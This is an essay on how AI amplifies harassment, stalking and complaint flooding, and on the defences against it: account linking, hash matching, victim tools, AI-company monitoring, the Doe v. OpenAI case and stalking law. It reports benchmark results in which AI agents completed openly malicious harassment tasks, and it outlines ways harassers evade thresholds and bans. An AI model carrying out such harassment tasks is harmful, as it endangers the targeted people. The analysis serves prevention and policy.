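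Better detectors can't fix this, because the ombudsman needs to know something other than whether AI wrote the text. Detectors are still useful for narrower purposes, such as deciding which legal citations to check because they may be made up.

### Finding one person behind many accounts

If the flooder used only one name, the ombudsman could have found them without a detector by sorting the complaints by name. A harasser who uses 50 names is harder to find, but each false account leaves other traces that platforms and researchers have learned to use.

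Timing can expose coordinated accounts. In 2014 Qiang Cao and colleagues described SynchroTrap, which Facebook used to find accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time. In a month it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns, and in checks of each type of campaign at least 99% of the flagged accounts were malicious. But the system was designed for large groups, so it might miss a harasser with ten accounts. Timing can also expose a single agent, as MJ Rathbun's 59-hour activity record did. However, the agent in Gressel and colleagues' scam experiment went offline every night, and an operator could remove the clue the same way.

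Shared devices and internet addresses are stronger evidence. In *An Army of Me* (2017), Srijan Kumar and colleagues used addresses to find more than 3,600 sockpuppets (false accounts run by somebody who already has one) in nine online discussion communities. They then tested whether software could find the same accounts from their behaviour and writing. The score was the chance that the software would rank a true case above a false one, so guessing would score 50%. The software scored 68% at identifying whether a single account was a sockpuppet, but 91% at identifying whether two accounts belonged to the same person.

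Some of the clues in that study came from the text, where sockpuppets wrote shorter posts and used "I" more often. Those clues are probably weaker now, because an LLM can write each account's posts in a different style. The facts in the posts are harder to disguise, because a harasser who wants to hurt a particular person has to keep mentioning things about that person.

Deanonymization software, described earlier as a danger to pseudonymous people, can also link a harasser's accounts. It would probably find fewer of them than the results on split Reddit histories suggest, because Lermen and colleagues warn that two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

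### Why a common target helps most

False matches become a serious problem when a platform compares every account with every other. A set of n accounts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 accounts make almost 50 million pairs. If the software wrongly links one pair in 100,000, it produces about 500 false links. A group of 200 accounts that have all reviewed the same dentist contains only 19,900 pairs, and the same software would make a false link in about one such group in five. Looking first for accounts with a common target excludes nearly all the innocent pairs from the comparison.

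It also lets weak clues add up. In a variation on the example of the 10,000 complaints, the flooder uses many names, 40 of the 50 complaints come from accounts less than a day old, and all 50 attack the same housing officer. Among honest complainants, 5% have new accounts, 2% complain about that officer and 18% use AI. All of these shares except the 18% are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three traits are independent.

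| What staff look for | Flooder's complaints | Honest complaints | Share from the flooder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writing (perfect detector) | 50 | 1,791 | 2.7% |
| New account and that officer | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| All of these | 40 | 2 | 96% |

Account age and the common target contribute most to identifying a flood of complaints. The detector improves the result only if the flooder uses AI, and an office with just 50 complaints to read can probably manage without it.

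The assumption of independence fails when an officer has done something wrong. If a local newspaper reports that the officer lost the files of 40 tenants, all 40 may open accounts that evening and complain about the officer. Some may use the same computer at a tenants' advice centre. They would look like a flooder by every measure in the table. An office should therefore contact a few of the complainants before it rejects the group, since a flooder posing as tenants usually can't describe their flats the way real tenants can.

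### Campaigns that look small to each platform

All of these methods need somebody who can see the whole campaign. Suppose each of 12 services reviews an account only after it has sent ten unwanted messages to the same person in a week. A harasser who sends someone five messages on each service that week has sent 60 without triggering a review. If every service has the same threshold T, a harasser can send almost T × P messages across P services before any of them reacts.

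James Florence had 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, or about two on each. He would have looked to most of those companies like someone with a spare account. A victim sees much more of a campaign than any one platform does, but she may not know about letters to her employer or a fake profile on a site she has never visited. A harasser who has an AI agent running the accounts can spread messages across platforms with little extra effort.

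Since 2023, Discord, Google, Meta, Snap and other companies have used a programme called Lantern to share details, such as usernames and email addresses, connected with the sexual exploitation of children. During its pilot, Meta used links supplied by the file-hosting company Mega to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. No similar programme seems to exist for the stalking of adults. One would be harder to run, because a single unwanted message may be lawful, while an image of child abuse is illegal wherever it appears.

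Adults whose intimate images are circulating can use StopNCII.org, run by the charity behind the Revenge Porn Helpline. Software on the victim's device computes a hash of each image, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating services, including Facebook, TikTok and Reddit, then look for matching uploads. Unlike C2PA's hashes, these stay similar when someone resizes or compresses the image.

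Hash matching works well when a harasser reuses images. Florence allegedly posted 128 images of one victim 687 times, so 128 hashes could have covered all 687 posts on a participating site. If a harasser made a new AI fake for every post, the victim would have to find and submit 687 images, and the site could not match each one until she did. Fast image generation may therefore do more to weaken hash matching than to increase the number of posts.

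### Tools for victims

The victim is often the only person who sees the messages from several services, so some developers have built tools for her. DocuSAFE, an app from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence, lets a victim keep screenshots, dates and descriptions of incidents in one log. Police can see from such a log that five messages on each of 12 services are part of one campaign of 60. The victim has to enter everything herself, so her work grows with the harasser's output, and she has to reread each message. An abuser who checks her phone may also find the app.

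Software could take over much of this work if platforms let it read the messages. In 2022 Google's Jigsaw unit released the code for Harassment Manager, which helped people sort and save the abuse they received on Twitter and block the senders. The company Block Party offered a similar filter. Both relied on Twitter's API, and Block Party suspended its product after Twitter began charging heavily for access in 2023. A tool that covers 12 services depends on 12 companies to keep access open and affordable.

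An LLM could now sort a victim's messages, mark the threats and draft a timeline for the police, so she would only have to read the important ones. A personal agent with access to her accounts could do this without a special agreement with each platform. But if the software left out a threat because it was politely worded, the victim might not learn of it in time, and if it invented one, a defence lawyer would use that to discredit the rest of her evidence.

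### The privacy cost of linking accounts

Software that links a stalker's accounts can also link anyone else's. Lermen and colleagues count linking a person's pseudonymous accounts as a threat in its own right. A gay teenager may have one account for family and another for friends, and a nurse may complain about a hospital under an invented name. If a platform routinely linked all its users' accounts, a dishonest employee or a hacker could steal the list, which would include stalking victims who had opened new accounts to escape their stalkers.

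Mistakes do more harm when companies tell each other which accounts they have linked to a harasser. If a platform with ten million users wrongly links one in 1,000 of them to a harasser, it may ban 10,000 innocent people. They can still use other services if the platform acts alone, but if 12 companies share the list, they may lose their accounts with all of them at once and not know which company made the mistake. StopNCII avoids most of this problem because its participants share hashes of images rather than people's identities, but there is no equivalent hash for a campaign of varied messages.

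Comparing accounts intrudes much less on privacy if a platform does it only after a complaint, and only for accounts that have contacted or written about the person who complained. This also reduces false links, as in the example of the dentist's 200 reviewers. Companies could exchange information under the same condition, with the victim's consent, and delete it when the case ends. They would miss harassers whom nobody had reported, but that seems acceptable if it avoids monitoring everyone else.

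A harasser could still abuse such a system by complaining first. A man who suspected an anonymous account belonged to his former wife might report it for harassment and hope the platform would confirm the link. The platform would have to investigate without telling the complainant which accounts it had linked.

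## Refusals, account bans and the law

The company that runs a model can see a harasser's requests, including drafts he hasn't sent, which recipients and social networks can't see. The model can refuse a request, a monitor (usually another AI system) can flag the conversation for staff to read, staff can suspend the account, and the company can warn the victim or the police. A refusal stops one item, while a suspension stops everything from that account. Only a warning helps against what the harasser does without AI, such as waiting outside the victim's gym.

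### One harsh letter and a hundred

Whether a model refuses a request depends mostly on the current conversation. If someone asks for a stern letter to a builder who kept a deposit and vanished, the model should write it. A harasser's request may look the same, and then only the number of requests shows that he is harassing someone.

Suppose that in one month 100,000 people each ask a chatbot for one harsh letter about a named person, and 100 of them are harassers. Refusing them all would turn away 99,900 honest users. Suppose another 60 people each ask for a hundred letters about a single person, and 50 of these users are harassers. The other ten might include a paralegal and a novelist, and staff could read all 60 accounts in a few days. These numbers are invented, but people who ask for many letters about one person are probably much rarer than those who ask for one, and much more likely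 to be harassers.

The company can notice the hundred letters only by counting across conversations, because a harasser can start a new conversation for each letter. Its software also has to link "my ex", a first name and a job title to the same woman. This would amount to keeping a record of whom each user writes about, which many honest users would dislike. The company would still miss someone who asks for one document and sends it to a hundred people, or who divides the work among several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

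### Tests of refusal

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of whether agents refuse harmful work, is now mainly of historical interest. It included ten tasks in each of 11 categories, including harassment. Each of the 110 tasks came in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to use first. The agents had imitation tools, such as a search engine and an email program, so nothing they sent reached anyone.

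The score depended on how much of the task an agent completed, so a model that agreed to help but did the task badly scored poorly. Many leading models of the time carried out a large number of openly malicious tasks without anyone trying to trick them. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that a model trained to refuse harmful requests as a chatbot may not refuse them as reliably when it works as an agent.

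OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 gives a somewhat newer result for chat. On a set of difficult conversations involving threatening harassment, the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered acceptably about three-quarters of the time, compared with about two-thirds for the older o3. Ordinary requests are easier, so the model should fail less often in normal use. GPT-5 is itself well behind the models of late 2026, and neither result measures their performance. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, a 2025 benchmark, tested harassment over several turns of conversation and also found that safeguards could fail.

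A model could pass all these tests and still write fifty polite complaints about the same housing officer, because the tests use obviously harmful requests. A better test would spread fifty mild requests about one person over fifty conversations and check whether the company's systems reacted. It would also include honest users who look suspicious, such as a woman who pastes in her stalker's threats and asks for help describing them to a judge, to catch models that refuse whenever they see a threat.

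### OpenAI's handling of the Doe account

According to the complaint Edelson PC filed for Jane Doe, OpenAI had several chances to stop her former boyfriend, who was sending people clinical-style reports about her. On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologised for deactivating it "incorrectly". Doe's lawyers attribute the reversal to a human reviewer.

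The man then asked OpenAI's safety team to restore his paid subscription. His email allegedly included a link to one of the reports, which had Doe's full name in its title. In a later message he claimed to be writing 215 scientific papers "so fast I don't even have time to read". OpenAI's staff treated the matter as a login problem and offered to look at a screen recording.

Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on 13 November. She named the man, gave his email address, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing her complaint, which it called "extremely serious and troubling". She alleges that she heard nothing more and that he kept his access.

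OpenAI's software may have flagged him for the wrong danger. Doe's lawyers point to a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation". In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that it concerned the man's theory that sleep apnoea in mothers suffocates unborn babies. If a similar conversation caused the August flag, the reviewer may have been right that the man wasn't planning a massacre but still missed the harassment. Doe's lawyers, however, argue that the charges he later faced over alleged bomb threats confirm the original flag. They also cite a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but the screenshot showing both titles dates from about four weeks after the reviewer restored the account.

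In April 2026 a court released the man because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. This is hard to reconcile with the November emails, unless OpenAI meant his release. Doe sued on 9 April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it was reviewing Doe's filing and had improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of mental distress.

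Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked that OpenAI not only suspend the user's account but also check for new ones, tell Doe if he tried to log in, warn the police and anyone else his conversations put at risk, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI's lawyers had agreed only to suspend the account and take some steps against new ones.

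On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the logs within four days. Bloomberg Government's report of the order mentions no duty to warn anyone. Harrison Dupré reports in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* that one of Doe's lawyers said the man had threatened Doe again since his release.

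### Threats passed to the FBI

In August 2026, news outlets reported a case in which OpenAI had gone to the authorities without a lawsuit. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began confiding in ChatGPT in March after his girlfriend left him. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that his messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill her.

OpenAI's automated system flagged a man's ChatGPT conversations, staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, according to 爱范儿. In May the FBI passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff, whose officers arrested him about six days later. His former girlfriend had kept screenshots of harassing messages he sent from a series of temporary phone numbers. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other felonies, and a judge gave him eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had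 never owned the guns he described to ChatGPT, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but it did not tell the police. The company explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that it had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for doing so. After the ban, the user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the company has since lowered the threshold and will now report a credible and imminent threat even if the user hasn't revealed a target, means and timing.

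| Case | What OpenAI flagged | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Possible real-world violence | Banned the account and did not tell the police |
| Doe, August 2025 (alleged) | "Mass Casualty Weapons" | Deactivated the account and restored it the next day |
| Zhou, spring 2026 | Threats to kill his former girlfriend | Told the FBI |

The lower threshold may have helped in Zhou's case. But he used ChatGPT to describe a plan, and no report mentions it writing the messages he sent. Doe's former boyfriend allegedly used it to produce the harassment itself. OpenAI says it may contact the police over an imminent threat of serious physical harm, and a false psychological report isn't one, however many people receive it. The rule is therefore best at catching people who say they will kill someone, and it does little to limit how much a harasser produces.

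### Reading private conversations

This monitoring reduces every user's privacy. If a service had 500 million users and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them each month, staff would read the private conversations of 50,000 innocent people. If staff then wrongly reported 1% of those people, police would visit 500 innocent people a month, some of them in the middle of a mental health crisis. These rates are invented, but a large service would need a very low error rate to avoid mistakes on this scale.

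爱范儿 points out that people may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they know that staff may read their messages. A man who admits to violent thoughts might be looking for a reason not to act on them. Therapists have faced this problem since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, in which California's supreme court held that they must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Unlike a therapist, a reviewer at an AI company doesn't know the person and may have only a few pages of text, with no way to tell whether they describe a real plan or a short story.

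American law lets a company voluntarily disclose a user's messages in an emergency, but largely leaves the company to decide when to do so. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a law requiring AI companies to report serious threats, with experts screening them first to avoid needless police visits. OpenAI denies that it already has a general duty of this kind. In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

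Acting on victims' complaints would intrude much less than monitoring everyone. Doe's email identified one account, and she could tell OpenAI that the reports were reaching her family and that she wanted them to stop, which monitoring couldn't show. OpenAI could also have searched that account for the text she had received. A match would have confirmed the source without an AI-text detector, and a malicious person couldn't easily get a stranger banned this way, because the text wouldn't be in the stranger's account. Relying on complaints wouldn't stop someone like Zhou, who told ChatGPT that his former girlfriend didn't know about his threats, because victims can't complain about threats they don't know about. Monitoring for threats to life therefore still seems justified, but for ordinary harassment a fast, competent response to victims would probably achieve more.

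### What a ban can't reach

A harasser who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to ban. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones.

A gap of several years between the newest models and those without safeguards would hardly matter for writing letters, since GPT-4 could write a convincing complaint in 2023. The gap matters more for agents that have to work for days without supervision. If an AI company finds a reliable way to stop its newest agent from harassing people, a harasser may have to wait only a few months for a similar one without the safeguard. But a harasser who rents a server to run a large model can still lose the server account.

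Many harassers will never go to the trouble of switching to another AI tool. When Doe's former boyfriend lost part of his access to ChatGPT, he could have used many other chatbots. Instead, he wrote to OpenAI, called it "a matter of life or death" and begged someone to phone him. A lasting ban might have interrupted him for some time, but it might also have made him angrier.

### How the law counts messages

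Stalking laws punish a pattern of behaviour, so they cover repetition directly. They require far fewer acts than a harasser can produce with AI.

| Law | Repetition required | What else prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| US federal cyberstalking law | A "course of conduct", meaning two or more acts with a continuing purpose | Intent to harass, intimidate, injure, kill or spy on someone, and either reasonable fear of death or serious injury or substantial emotional distress |
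| Stalking law in England and Wales | Conduct on at least two occasions | The behaviour amounts to stalking, and the offender knew or should have known it was harassment |
| EU directive on violence against women, cyber harassment by one person | Repeated or continuous threats | The threats are likely to make the victim seriously fear for their safety |
| US Take It Down Act | None, so one image is enough | The offender knowingly published an intimate image, real or fake, without consent |

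Under the American and English stalking laws, messages after the second add only to the evidence and perhaps to the sentence. US federal prosecutors usually bring one cyberstalking count per victim, not one per message. A Florida man, Ibarra, sent one of his two victims threatening messages for almost 20 months and pleaded guilty to two counts, according to the Justice Department. Each count normally carries up to five years in prison, the maximum the department cited in Joshua Stilman's case. Someone who used an AI agent to send the same two people ten times as many messages would probably face the same two counts.

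In England and Wales, the more serious stalking offence carries up to ten years in prison. It covers a course of conduct that makes someone fear violence at least twice, or that causes serious alarm or distress with a substantial effect on daily life. Parliament listed examples of stalking in 2012, and one of them, publishing material falsely presented as the victim's, fits James Florence's chatbots well. The law is less suited to complaint flooding. Someone who sends a council fifty complaints about one officer can argue that complaining was reasonable, which is a defence to harassment, and some of the complaints may be justified.

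The EU directive, which member states must put into national law by June 2027, requires countries to criminalise public abuse that is merely insulting only when the offender acts "together with other persons" and serious psychological harm is likely. Legislators had online mobs in mind. One person with fifty AI-run accounts can look like a mob to the victim but is still acting alone, so the directive doesn't require countries to punish that person unless the posts contain threats or fall under another offence, such as publishing the victim's details to incite others against her. Countries can go further, and some already have broader harassment laws.

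Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a victim's valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Like hash matching, this works less well when a harasser generates a new fake for every post.

### Orders that mention AI

A victim can also ask a court for a protective order, which typically forbids the harasser from contacting her directly or through someone else. Such an order should already cover an AI agent, because a man who sets one up to email his former wife is contacting her himself. It is less clear whether the order covers an agent that he started before it was issued and failed to turn off. A judge could avoid that question by ordering him to shut down any software that contacts her or posts about her.

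Banning him from using AI altogether is harder to justify. At the hearing in Doe's case, OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 ruling in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law barring registered sex offenders from social media. The company argued that blocking a man from ChatGPT for every purpose, including looking things up, would be similarly overbroad. Volokh agrees that the order raises serious free speech concerns, particularly because the man wasn't a party to the case and the court didn't hear his side. He asks whether a judge could also cut off someone's Gmail account. OpenAI can constitutionally choose to close an account, but the First Amendment applies when a court orders it to.

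A total ban would also be hard to enforce because AI is now built into search engines, phones and word processors. A narrower order could forbid the man from using AI to write about Doe or imitate her, but let him use it for unrelated purposes, such as asking about his tax return. A judge could punish a breach of that order without first deciding whether he may use the internet.

An ordinary protective order binds the harasser but generally not OpenAI. Judge Kahn could issue an order to OpenAI because Doe had sued the company, which few victims can afford to do, and that order covered only OpenAI's products. A victim can still send an AI company a copy of an ordinary protective order. The company doesn't have to act on it, but its staff can consider the judge's finding when the harasser's requests look harmless, such as a polite request for another letter.

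Doe's lawsuit also asks the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people for any user. Such a ban might have prevented the reports about her, and it wouldn't require anyone to count a user's requests. But it could also stop ChatGPT from telling a woman whether her partner's behaviour fits a pattern of abuse, unless the court distinguished a private answer from a scored document that looks ready to send.
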